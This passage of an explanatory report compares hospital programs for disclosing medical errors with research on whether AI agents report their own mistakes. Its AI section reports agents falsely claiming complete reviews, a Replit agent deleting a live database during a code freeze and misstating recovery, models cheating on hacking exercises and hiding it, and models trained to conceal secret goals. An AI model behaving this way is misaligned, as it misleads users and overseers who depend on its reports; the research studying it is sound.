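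CMS planned to publish the first scores on Care Compare, Medicare's website for comparing hospitals, in its October 2026 release. Hospitals could check their results between August 20 and September 18, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Public Reporting Preview Quick Reference Guide* (2026). At the start of October, there was no public count of how many hospitals had claimed to have a CRP.

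When the scores appear, they can be compared with what Sokol-Hessner and colleagues wrote in January 2025, which was that most health care organizations didn't seem to have a CRP and that many of those with one didn't routinely measure it. If that was still true during 2025, most hospitals should have answered "No" to at least one of the two statements, and few should score a 5. A large number of 5s would mean that hospitals either improved very quickly or read the statements generously.

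### Having a program and using it

Even a truthful "Yes" is weak evidence of what happens to a particular patient. Suppose a hospital seriously harms 200 patients in a year. Its staff recognize 100 of these cases, start the CRP process for 60 and complete it for 54. The hospital could tell its board that it completed the process in 90 percent of CRP cases, even though only 27 percent of the harmed patients received what the program promises.

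The largest loss in this example occurs before the program begins, when staff don't recognize the harm. That is realistic, given how much harm hospitals missed in the inspector general's study of Medicare patients. A law or public score aimed at the later steps won't help patients whose harm goes unrecognized unless it also makes hospitals look for harm.

The number of cases lost at the next step depends on how a hospital defines a case that belongs in the program. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found a wide range of definitions in published studies, including one that was just "unexpected adverse outcomes". More elaborate ones included events above a set level of harm, events that led to an unplanned procedure or a transfer to intensive care, and cases in which a patient or clinician asked for the program. Some also included any case with a claim or lawsuit. A hospital that waits for a serious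 injury and a complaint will have fewer cases and may handle nearly all of them well. It may therefore report a higher completion rate than a hospital that starts the process for every unexpected outcome, even if the second hospital tells far more patients.

Hospitals may also use a program selectively. It is easier to begin the conversation when the error is obvious and the family is friendly than when a powerful surgeon denies doing anything wrong. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues warn that patients of lower socioeconomic status are at particular risk of poor experiences after harm. An overall completion rate could hide this, so they want hospitals to measure whether different groups of patients receive the same response.

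### What hospitals could measure

Hospitals have had lists of possible CRP measures for years. Between 2018 and 2020, the University of Washington's Collaborative for Accountability and Improvement and the research group Ariadne Labs developed a comprehensive set, which several health systems tested. Donations from families whose relatives had died from medical errors paid for the work. But Sokol-Hessner and colleagues write that efforts like this have not led to widespread or lasting measurement, and they knew of no organization with a comprehensive measurement system.

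The researchers mainly blame the work involved. Hospital software for tracking incidents and claims usually isn't set up for CRPs, so most organizations that track them at all use separate spreadsheets. A safety officer with several open cases then has to enter the same events twice. The researchers want software vendors involved from the start and suggest that artificial intelligence could help find cases and reduce paperwork.

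Fear of plaintiffs' attorneys is another obstacle, and public hospitals also worry that people will request the records.

A group of hospitals with CRPs therefore began with a small set of measures. These cover the program's setting, its team, and the first stage of the process, when staff identify a case and start the response. Even a new program has to complete that stage, and the later stages depend on it. A hospital could count the events that met its definition and how many of them led to a prompt conversation with the patient. The group has published definitions for these measures, and hospitals are testing them.

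Sokol-Hessner and colleagues also describe the opposite strategy, which starts with patients' experiences and examines the process only when the results are poor. They advise asking patients about honesty, respect, compassion, fairness, trust and the quality of communication rather than satisfaction, since hardly anyone is satisfied after a serious injury. Clinicians' experience matters too, including how the program affects their liability and insurance premiums.

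Process measures are easier to start with, but measures of what patients experienced would be more useful. In the insulin example, a hospital could record a prompt conversation, a completed form and a letter, and count the disclosure as a success, even if the patient reported that nobody had told her about the wrong dose. A survey of patients would miss anyone whose case never entered the program, so the hospital would also need to review a sample of medical records for harm that staff overlooked.

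The lack of agreed measures also makes the second CRP statement hard to answer. Hospitals had to declare whether they used "standard measures" during 2025, but that January Sokol-Hessner and colleagues were still calling for a nationally recognized set. A hospital that used the small published set could reasonably say "Yes", and perhaps so could one that wrote its own set and applied it every quarter, although the figures their boards saw would not be comparable.

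Most of the people promoting these measures also work to spread CRPs. Sokol-Hessner, for example, is an associate director of the Washington collaborative that helped develop the comprehensive set. His position gives him a reason to favor more measurement, but it also makes him more believable when he says that programs are rarely measured, since that is awkward for a supporter to admit.

### Should disclosure be mandatory?

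The best argument for a mandate is that voluntary adoption has left most patients out. After more than two decades of published results from Lexington and Michigan, most American hospitals don't appear to have a CRP. The hospitals that volunteer tend to have committed leaders, so voluntary programs are less likely to reach patients harmed at hospitals with a strong habit of silence, who have more need of an explanation. A legal duty gives those patients a minimum, even if it is only a conversation and a letter.

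A duty to disclose can also help a doctor who already wants to tell the patient. If the hospital's lawyers or her insurer advise silence, she can tell them silence would break the law. This takes away a convenient reason for delay, though it doesn't remove shame or the fear of a furious family.

Opponents can reply that hospitals will do the minimum. Benjamin and Gallagher warn of "check-the-box" programs in hospitals that comply with a mandate without accepting its purpose. Gallagher also told UW Medicine that some organizations might be content to tick the box on the federal form. The experiments on apologies give this worry some support, since a single written sentence did little and the most helpful response changed as the conversation went on. A law that makes a hospital send a letter within seven days can't easily make someone sit down with the patient and answer their questions about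 it.

The favorable results on claims and costs came from hospitals that chose to disclose and usually offered compensation too, so they also don't show how a mandate would affect hospitals' finances. England's duty and Pennsylvania's rule require disclosure but not an offer of compensation, so claims could rise. That wouldn't necessarily be a reason to repeal such a law, but a government that promised hospitals savings based on Michigan's figures could easily be wrong.

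Benjamin and Gallagher favor incentives for reliable programs and recognition for the best ones. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues suggest that good measures might one day support accreditation or financial rewards, but only after rigorous testing, since a bad measure could penalize the wrong hospitals. Both proposals avoid forcing one procedure on every case, but the rewards would mostly go to hospitals that are already willing to disclose.

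Some help for less willing hospitals already exists. For example, the Massachusetts patient safety agency assists organizations that want to set up a program, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *New CMS rule incentivizes safety practices and strategies*. Large jury awards may also persuade some executives. Gallagher says recent verdicts of more than $100 million have led hospital leaders to seek advice from the center he co-founded. He has a stake in that demand, but the motive is plausible. The threat of a huge verdict works best for injuries severe enough to produce one, so it doesn't help a patient with a $40,000 injury whom no lawyer will represent.

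A short legal duty is easier to justify than a mandate for a full CRP. Any hospital can promptly tell a patient what it knows, say if there was an error, and report its findings later, and patients need that information whatever its effect on liability costs. A full program also depends on insurers, investigators and money for settlements, and Victoria's experience suggests that detailed rules fit some cases badly. The duty should cover the error as well as the harm, because doctors often mention only the harm.

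Inspectors would still need a way to find the patients who were told nothing. They could check a sample of medical records for cases of serious harm and ask the patients involved what the hospital had told them. If a region introduced the duty in stages, the same interviews would help show whether the duty had made disclosure more common. The interviewers would have to be ready to break the news, since some patients would be learning of the harm for the first time.

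## Do AI agents tell users about their mistakes, and can training make them?

AI agents often leave their mistakes out of their reports to users, and sometimes claim to have done work they skipped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) found that agents gave a misleading account of four in five reviews they had left incomplete. Training can make models much more likely to admit a fault when asked about it, but there is far less evidence that it makes them tell the user unprompted.

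### How reward can favor a clean report

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code works.

Suppose a user asks an agent to review 40 files and it opens only 25. Its report could admit this or claim that it reviewed all 40. A grader who sees only the report might give the honest version 0.6 points and the false one 0.9, because the false one seems to describe a finished job. Over thousands of tasks, scores like these would train the model to claim complete reviews, although nobody intended it.

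Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results. They note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Many developers also give a whole attempt a single score, so training can reinforce a false sentence in the agent's report along with everything else in a high-scoring attempt. A grader could catch the false sentence by comparing the report with the record of the agent's tool calls (the files it opened and the commands it ran).

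A different explanation is that the training tasks were too easy. If the model always finished the work it reported, the grader never had a false claim to penalize, and false claims would appear only later, on longer and more tedious jobs. Better graders wouldn't fix this unless the training also included tasks that agents tend to leave unfinished. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

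### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI agent, which builds software from typed instructions. He had called a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to be changed. On the ninth day of the trial, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database, according to Tom's Hardware. He already distrusted its reports. The day before, he had asked it to write an email apologizing for earlier problems and found lies or half-truths in it.

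When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent admitted it. In screenshots he posted, it called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show him all changes first (SFist, 2025). The admission was accurate about the deletion, but "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, because a model trained on human writing may produce the explanation a person would give, whatever actually led to the deletion.

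The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his July 18 posts, which LatestLY reproduces. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, according to Fortune (2025).

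Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can't change the code. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) simplifies the case, citing it as an example of an agent that deleted a database and then lied about having done so. Lemkin's posts show that the agent admitted the deletion when asked but misreported whether he could recover the data.

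### Unaware, silent or unclear

A user can fail to learn of a mistake because the agent doesn't know it made one, because it knows but leaves the mistake out, or because it mentions the mistake where the user won't notice, such as in a caveat below a confident answer. The false statement about the rollback could have come from ignorance or from invention, which have different remedies. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) draws a related distinction between an agent that faithfully reports a mistaken judgment and one that misreports its judgment.

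Here, a model "knows" about a problem if it identifies the problem when someone asks directly, which researchers can test. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) used this test on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model received logs of an agent's work in which a narrow database query returned results and a broader one never did. Each log ended with a user's question that only the broader query could answer.

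Rocchia first asked the model whether any tool call had left data missing, and it answered yes for all 110 logs. He then had it answer the user in 100 of these logs, without asking that question first. In 73 cases it answered from the narrow results and didn't mention the missing data. Adding "Be honest in your response." changed this a great deal, as it had in an earlier study of GPT-5.5 by Huang and colleagues.

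| Model and instruction | Left out the gap | Mentioned it but answered anyway | Said it couldn't answer yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no extra instruction | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to be honest | 9% | 83% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5, no extra instruction | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, told to be honest | 2% | 98% | 0% |

The honesty instruction mostly turned silence into a caveat attached to an answer based on the wrong data. A careful reader would be warned, but someone who copied the number into a slide would not. (The rise from 2 to 8 percent in the last column is doubtful, because Rocchia checked a sample of the answers that an AI judge had put there and agreed with 11 of 15.)

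The 110 correct answers show that the model could find the gap when asked, but not that it had noticed it earlier. Rocchia also gave the model little time to reason and used logs written by a separate model. An agent reporting on its own work might do better or worse.

### Four in five incomplete reviews

Smyth and colleagues tested agents on work the agents did themselves. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for a job fit within each model's memory limit, and nothing was broken or missing. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they scoped their reviews, so a partial review was acceptable as long as the agent disclosed it.

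A program then checked the tool calls and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to that file had reached the model, which is a very generous standard. Another AI model compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't opened.

Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent). They admitted the omission in 19.6 percent of those 774 runs, didn't mention it in 27.5 percent, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent.

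| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Grok 4.6 usually didn't say how much it had reviewed, but it rarely made a false claim. Claude Opus 5 always reported how much it had reviewed and was wrong more often than right. More capable models were not clearly more honest than less capable ones from the same company. Requiring agents to delegate part of the work to other agents led them to open more files, but it didn't make their reports on incomplete reviews more honest, and the Claude models' reports got worse.

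Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58 percent of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77 percent, but their users at least knew about the gap.

These rates apply to jobs that the researchers designed to strain thoroughness, after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that concealed its omissions from one that didn't notice them. The model had access to a record of every file it opened, but it may never have compared that record with the list of files it was supposed to read.

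### What the companies and governments report

Anthropic's own tests suggest more progress. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. In one of the company's tests, a model has to summarize a coding session in which tests failed and features were never built. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 4.6 percent for Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's blog.

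Yet in tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 gave misleading reports on 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. Both results can be right, because failed tests are easy to see in a coding session and the model only has to repeat them. Nothing marks a file that the agent never opened, so the agent has to go back and check whether it missed any. Training may have made the model more willing to report failures it can easily see without making it look for the others.

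OpenAI has also tried to correct this fault through training. After o3, it gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested were released after that change, and 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The training may have helped with impossible tasks, but it evidently didn't carry over to tedious ones.

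OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest flagship model, received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That figure covers what the model did, so it doesn't show how honestly the model reported its actions. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Monitors read that reasoning to catch problems the final report leaves out.

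Agents also don't reliably admit to actions they weren't allowed to take. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules and a set path to the solution. All five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI concluded that asking the model is not a reliable way to detect cheating.

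Tests like these set out to provoke failures. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, giving agents obstacles such as broken tools and missing files, and found that the agents concealed their failures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) instead examined ordinary use, analyzing 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 percent of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its user wanted. Because this is a share of those episodes rather than of all sessions, it doesn't show how often users get false reports. The analysis also relies on chat logs, which may contain no sign of a false report that fooled the developer.

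### The same training can produce honest and dishonest models

Training can make a model less honest even when the grader doesn't reward false reports. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles that require combining four numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 make 24 as 7 × 3 + 5 − 2. The model first learned from examples to admit when an attempt failed. The researchers then rewarded it only for correct solutions and repeated this training 20 times.

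The 20 resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles. When they failed, the most honest model admitted it 90 percent of the time and the least honest 26 percent. The average was 63 percent, close to the 68 percent before this training. Ten models had become more honest and ten less honest. How the reward affected a model's honesty depended largely on chance, with no steady decline across the models.

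The rate of admission ranged from 19 to 85 percent across six versions that differed only in how the computer split up its calculations, which affects rounding. A developer who tests a model for honesty and then retrains it by the same recipe therefore can't assume that the new one will behave the same way.

Feng and colleagues also found that even a perfectly accurate grader can discourage admissions of failure. This kind of training has the model attempt a puzzle several times, then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Admissions appear only in failed attempts, so training penalizes the words of the admission along with the wrong answer. In a small pilot, shielding those words from the penalty raised the rate of admission by 19 percentage points on average. Later experiments didn't show that shielding made the results reliably more consistent.

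Inserting a message that the answer was wrong did not make admissions more consistent, but supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect. At least in this set-up, some of the difficulty was in starting the admission rather than in recognizing the failure.

A clear rule about when to say something may help. The researchers trained the model to use the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." without specifying when, and later found it in 0 to 90 percent of answers. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly to the end. But a marker is much easier to spot than one's own mistake, and these models were far smaller than commercial agents. In a test with a larger model, admissions also varied widely, but so did its ability to solve the puzzles.

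### Confession training

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to remove the penalty for honesty by rewarding a model's admission of its mistakes separately. The model does its task and writes its main answer, which a grader scores in the usual way. It then writes a separate confession about where its answer or actions fell short. A judge scores the confession only for accuracy, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

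Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests, and the agent deletes the test. The grader gives the answer 1 point because no tests fail. The judge then gives the agent's confession 1 point if it is accurate and 0 if it is false.

| What the agent writes | Reward for the answer | Reward for the confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I deleted the test instead of fixing the program." | 1 | 1 | 2 |
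| "I completed the task as instructed." | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Owning up costs the model nothing, because it keeps the point for the answer and earns another for the confession. If the developers used the confession to take back the first point, the honest total would fall to 1 and match the total for lying. With any larger penalty, lying would pay better. (Hospital programs and apology laws also try to lower the cost of admitting a mistake.)

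The reward doesn't discourage the cheating itself, because an agent that properly fixed the program and accurately reported nothing wrong would also get 2 points. eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* makes the more general point that the method reveals misbehavior but doesn't correct the reward that encouraged it.

The example also assumes that the judge is always right. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a true confession and *b* the chance that it accepts a false one. Admitting the mistake earns *a* points on average and denying it earns *b*, so honesty earns more only when *a* > *b*. A judge with access to the deleted test might have *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2. A judge with access to only the finished program might accept the denial more often, and training would then reward lying in confessions too.

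OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5 Thinking. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests, the model rarely misbehaved without confessing. That is encouraging, but the experiments were fairly small, some confessions were inaccurate, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. It's also unclear whether the method would still work if people tried to make a model hide its misbehavior, or if more capable models learned to seem honest in their confessions.

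Confession training is best suited to an agent that knows about a problem but doesn't report it. An agent can't confess a mistake it doesn't know it made. The reward might encourage the agent to check its work before confessing, but only if the judge penalizes it for mistakes it leaves out.

### Teaching models to admit simple errors

Li and colleagues tested whether training a model to admit small errors would also make it reveal more serious secrets. They trained GPT-4.1 with a method called Self-Report Fine-Tuning, using 770 short conversations based on 385 factual questions at high-school level. Each question appeared in two conversations, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly in both cases.

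They then gave the model jobs with a secret second goal. In one, it had to book conference visitors' flights only on American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. The researchers told it to keep the goal confidential, and afterwards asked it whether it had a hidden objective.

The trained model nearly always admitted its secret goal, which the untrained model always denied. When it had no secret goal, it falsely admitted to one at most 1 percent of the time. Li and colleagues report that the model's F1 score, which combines the share of secrets it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of a possible 1. In longer questioning, the trained model also revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details of its goal, depending on the job.

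So few simple examples had a remarkable effect, even on long jobs where the model was directly ordered to keep quiet. But the trained model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. It also admitted less when the questioning opened with "What is your secret objective?" than when it opened with a multiple-choice question. And the researchers had put each secret in the model's instructions, where the model could easily find it, whereas an agent that accidentally deletes a file has no such record of its mistake in its instructions.

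The examples also taught the model to answer a question honestly, not to bring up its mistakes unprompted. Lemkin knew to ask because his database was gone, but a user whose agent skipped 15 files without saying so has no reason to ask.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared several ways of making models honest. The group, mostly from Anthropic, tested these methods in five situations where Claude models make false statements despite evidence that they have the correct information. In one, the model gives wrong answers when a question suggests that the user means harm. In another, the researchers had trained the model to follow a coded instruction and deny doing so.

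The best training method taught the model to respond honestly to unrelated requests that encouraged deception. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 percent, the highest of any combination. More complicated techniques, such as manipulating the model's internal activity, did worse. The 27 percent starting rate isn't typical of Claude, because the researchers chose or built situations in which the models lied.

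Models can also admit to errors they didn't make. In one of these situations, involving math problems, the model said it had made a mistake after 77 percent of its wrong solutions and 40 percent of its correct ones. If an agent apologizes that readily, users can't tell much from an apology about whether it actually made a mistake.

### Follow-ups and failures

Asking for a confession in the prompt would be cheaper than training. Rocchia tested this by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to add a structured record to its answer, with a section for anything still unresolved. The model stated the missing data in 29 of 100 records, compared with 5 when the record had no such section. But in about 70 percent of the records, the model declared that nothing was unresolved while the query was still pending.

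In a second run, all 30 records that mentioned the missing data came with answers that also mentioned it, and none of the 70 answers that left it out had a record that disclosed it. A user would therefore have learned nothing extra from the record. Rocchia wrote the software that the form came from, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate this result. He didn't train the model, and it wrote the record together with the answer instead of afterwards, so this isn't a failed replication of confession training.

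Asking an agent to check its report can even make the report less honest. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), researchers had agents write the same final report and changed only the last instruction. A reminder to re-check the report against the actions the agent had carried out increased the number of lies. But according to Rocchia, Guo and colleagues found that a specific instruction to report problems reduced deceptive reports when tools failed. The exact wording and the situation seem to matter a lot, so a developer would have to test each instruction.

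Dietz and colleagues raise a different concern, that confession training and Self-Report Fine-Tuning change the model that does the work and could make it worse at its job. They instead trained a small add-on that stays off while the model works and switches on to review the result. They tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading and never admit it. Without the add-on, the model admitted none of its bad responses. The add-on caught 96.6 percent of them and correctly passed 95.3 percent of the good ones.

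Efforts to train lie detectors have gone less well. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained for honesty was slightly better at spotting lies than an untrained one. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, August 2026) tested detectors trained on lies told by several models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to detect lies, and larger prompted models often did better than the trained detectors.

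Some of the earlier results may also mean less than they seemed to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that many models trained to lie for research don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A model that has come to believe its false statement is mistaken rather than lying, so a lie detector that misses it hasn't necessarily failed. It is likewise hard to tell whether an agent that misreports its work is lying or mistaken.

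### Does the confession reach the user?

Most of these methods deal with an agent that knows about a mistake and stays silent. Few help when the agent is unaware of its mistake, and few put the admission where a user will see it.

| Method | Agent doesn't know | Agent knows but omits it | User may not notice | Who receives the admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to be honest | Little help | Helps, often by adding a caveat | Often still a problem | The user |
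| Self-Report Fine-Tuning | No | Helps when someone asks | No | Whoever asks |
| General honesty training | No | Helps in part | Not tested | The user |
| Confession training | Only if it leads the agent to check | Helps | Only if the product displays the confession | Whoever requests the confession |
| Separate reviewer | Not clearly | Helps | No | The developer |
| Comparing the report with tool calls | Helps for actions on record | Helps | Only if the result is prominent | Whoever runs the comparison |

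Confession training does not guarantee that the user sees the confession. eWEEK describes confessions as a possible audit trail for regulators, internal risk teams and outside auditors. Dietz and colleagues remove their reviewer's output from the conversation, so it reaches neither the user nor the main model. An agent could therefore confess all its mistakes to its developer while its users read reports that don't mention them.

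The agent might keep leaving the deleted test out of its main answer. In the reward example, deleting the test still earns that answer its full point, and the confession's reward doesn't penalize the omission. To change what the user reads, a developer could show the confession beside the main answer, or also train the main answer for accuracy, using a grader that can see the tool calls.

Showing users every admission could produce more false alarms than real warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses contain a serious problem. A reviewer as accurate as the one Dietz and colleagues trained would flag about 19 of them, but also about 46 of the 980 good responses. About seven in ten warnings would be false alarms, and users who learned to skip warnings would miss the real problems too. A developer could reduce the false alarms by requiring each warning to cite a specific action in the agent's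 record, such as the command that deleted a test.

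## Which lessons from hospitals apply to AI agents?

The most applicable lesson from hospitals is that making it safe to admit mistakes does little good unless someone also finds the mistakes and repairs the damage. Hospitals are a poorer guide to how users will react, because a chatbot loses nothing by apologizing and people don't expect it to be accountable for what it does. Researchers who study AI apologies explicitly draw on studies of apologies between people. The other comparisons between hospitals and agents are inferences from separate evidence about each.

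### How an agent differs from a doctor

A doctor who admits an error may worry about a lawsuit, an insurer or a medical license. An AI agent faces none of these. Its training largely determines whether it reports a mistake, and its developer can change that training. No hospital has that much control over its doctors' motives. But the developer and the operator (the business that offers the agent to users) may both prefer silence, because either could lose customers if the agent keeps reporting its mistakes.

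An agent may also fail to notice its mistake. Doctors miss errors too, but a doctor who orders ten times the right dose of insulin will usually see the patient react, while an agent that skips a file gets no such signal.

Agents can report a mistake within seconds, faster than a hospital can. An improvement in training can reach every user, but so can a bad habit. If a model handles a million jobs a day and misreports its work in 1 of every 1,000, it gives users 1,000 false reports a day.

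Unlike a surgeon who has removed a kidney by mistake, an agent that deletes a file can often restore it. But the agent can't pay for the sales a shop lost while the file was missing. Only the operator or the developer can do that. A good hospital program offers both disclosure and compensation, and an agent's report provides at best the disclosure.

### Removing the penalty for admitting a mistake

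Apology laws removed one penalty for apologizing, and the best data show that lawsuits against non-surgeons increased afterwards. Hospitals that also investigated errors and compensated patients for harm mostly reported fewer claims or no clear change. For AI agents, the closest counterpart to apology laws is confession training, which rewards a model for accurately admitting a mistake without lowering its score for the task. The hospital evidence suggests that confession training alone would leave two problems unsolved. An agent can't confess a mistake it never noticed, and a user who learns that data is gone still needs someone to recover it.

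Suppose an agent makes 100 serious mistakes and notices 40. If training made it admit every mistake it notices, users would learn of 40. If an automatic check of its tool calls raised the number it notices to 80, users would learn of 56 even if the agent admitted only 70 percent of them.

The comparison is imperfect because an apology law is only a rule of evidence, and clinicians who admit mistakes still face shame, damage to their reputations and angry families. A confession reward directly reinforces a model's admissions of mistakes, so it could change behavior much more. Detecting mistakes also costs less with agents, because an operator can compare every report with the agent's record of its actions, whereas a hospital has to pay people to read charts.

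### Errors the user can't see

Doctors in the Gallagher survey were more likely to name an error if the patient would probably notice it. AI evaluations suggest a similar pattern. Newer Claude models usually reported failed tests but often misreported reviews in which they had left files unopened.

This link is also an inference, and it has a serious weakness. The doctors knew about the error and had some idea of what the patient would notice, but the agents may have missed the files they left unopened.

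Training could produce the pattern even in a model that never considers what the user can see. Suppose the grader from the earlier example, which gave an honest report 0.6 points and a false one 0.9, now gives nothing to a false report that it catches. If the chance of catching it is *p*, the false report earns 0.9(1 − *p*) on average. Honesty earns more when

0.6 > 0.9(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > 1/3.

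A grader might catch 90% of false reports about a program that crashes, but only 5% of those about a file nobody opened. Training would then favor an agent that is honest about the crash but says nothing about the file.

Researchers could test the comparison by giving an agent the same failure many times, confirming that it had noticed, and telling it in half the runs that the user would receive a full log. If it reported the failure more honestly in those runs, its reports would depend on what the user can see, as the doctors' answers did.

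### How people respond when a chatbot apologizes

Patients trust a doctor who plainly admits an error more than one who only expresses regret. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked what people want from a chatbot that has made a mistake. They drew on a philosopher's list of what makes an apology serious, which includes acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility and committing to reform.

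The 162 participants, recruited online, read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user named Alice. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who wanted to solve problems and work in teams. In the others, it invented a research paper or gave the wrong time for a reservation. Alice noticed the mistake each time. Participants then chose between two apologies, both followed by the same correction. The apologies were of three kinds. A "rote" apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one said what caused the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble it could cause.

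People generally preferred the explanation, but for the stereotyped career advice they favored empathy, and in the case of the invented paper they had no clear preference. The explanations may not have been equally useful. For the reservation, the chatbot said it had ignored a time zone. For the invented paper, it said only that it generates responses from patterns without checking them, which could explain almost any mistake.

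The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that report their own mistakes, because Alice always caught the error first and the correction always worked. A preference for one of two apologies also doesn't show trust in the chatbot. Like the hospital experiments, this one left out users who would never have found out about the error otherwise.

The type of mistake made no clear difference to how angry participants said they would be or whether they would stop using the chatbot. But they were more willing to trust its next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented paper or the stereotyped advice. Falsely claiming to have read every file is closer to inventing a paper, so an agent might lose more trust by making that claim than by skipping the files.

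Ashktorab and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments with robots and other automated systems, in which people favored much the same responses to errors that patients ask for. People found robots that apologized more likable and were more willing to use them again, and they considered a robot more capable if it also offered a plan to fix the error. Apologies with an acknowledgment and an explanation earned more trust than compensation alone, although compensation may have produced more immediate satisfaction. Systems that accepted responsibility for a fault kept more trust than those that shifted the blame.

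Responsibility is the element that applies least well to AI agents. Participants in the 2025 study rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their actions at an average of 2.5 out of 7, and about 31 percent explained their ratings by pointing to the people who build or use the chatbot. An agent's claim to take full responsibility may therefore mean little, but an admission such as "I overwrote the file" is still useful because it identifies the action that caused the loss.

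### Trust that an apology hasn't earned

A chatbot can apologize fluently and make the same mistake in its next answer. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, found that the chatbot's apologies were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement. Clearly wrong answers and statements about the chatbot's own limits both predicted less engagement.

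Apologies may restore trust in the conversation, as the paper suggests, but students who stay longer also have more chances to catch a mistake and receive an apology, so the apologies may not be why they stayed. The result for stated limits is more worrying, because a developer that trained a model to prolong conversations could end up rewarding apologies and discouraging honest statements such as "I can't open that file".

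In another experiment that Ashktorab and colleagues cite, human-like systems regained more trust when they blamed themselves, but machine-like systems regained more when they blamed outside causes. A developer who judged a machine-like agent's reports by how much trust they restored could train the agent to deflect blame.

Suppose an agent will get 10 of its next 100 answers wrong. A user who checks half of the answers will catch about five mistakes. If a warm apology reassures the user so much that they check only a fifth, they will catch about two and miss three more. Researchers should therefore measure whether an apology helps users decide which answers to check, as well as how users feel about the system. A good report of a mistake should lead users to check similar work more carefully until someone fixes the cause.

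### An agent overwrites customer records

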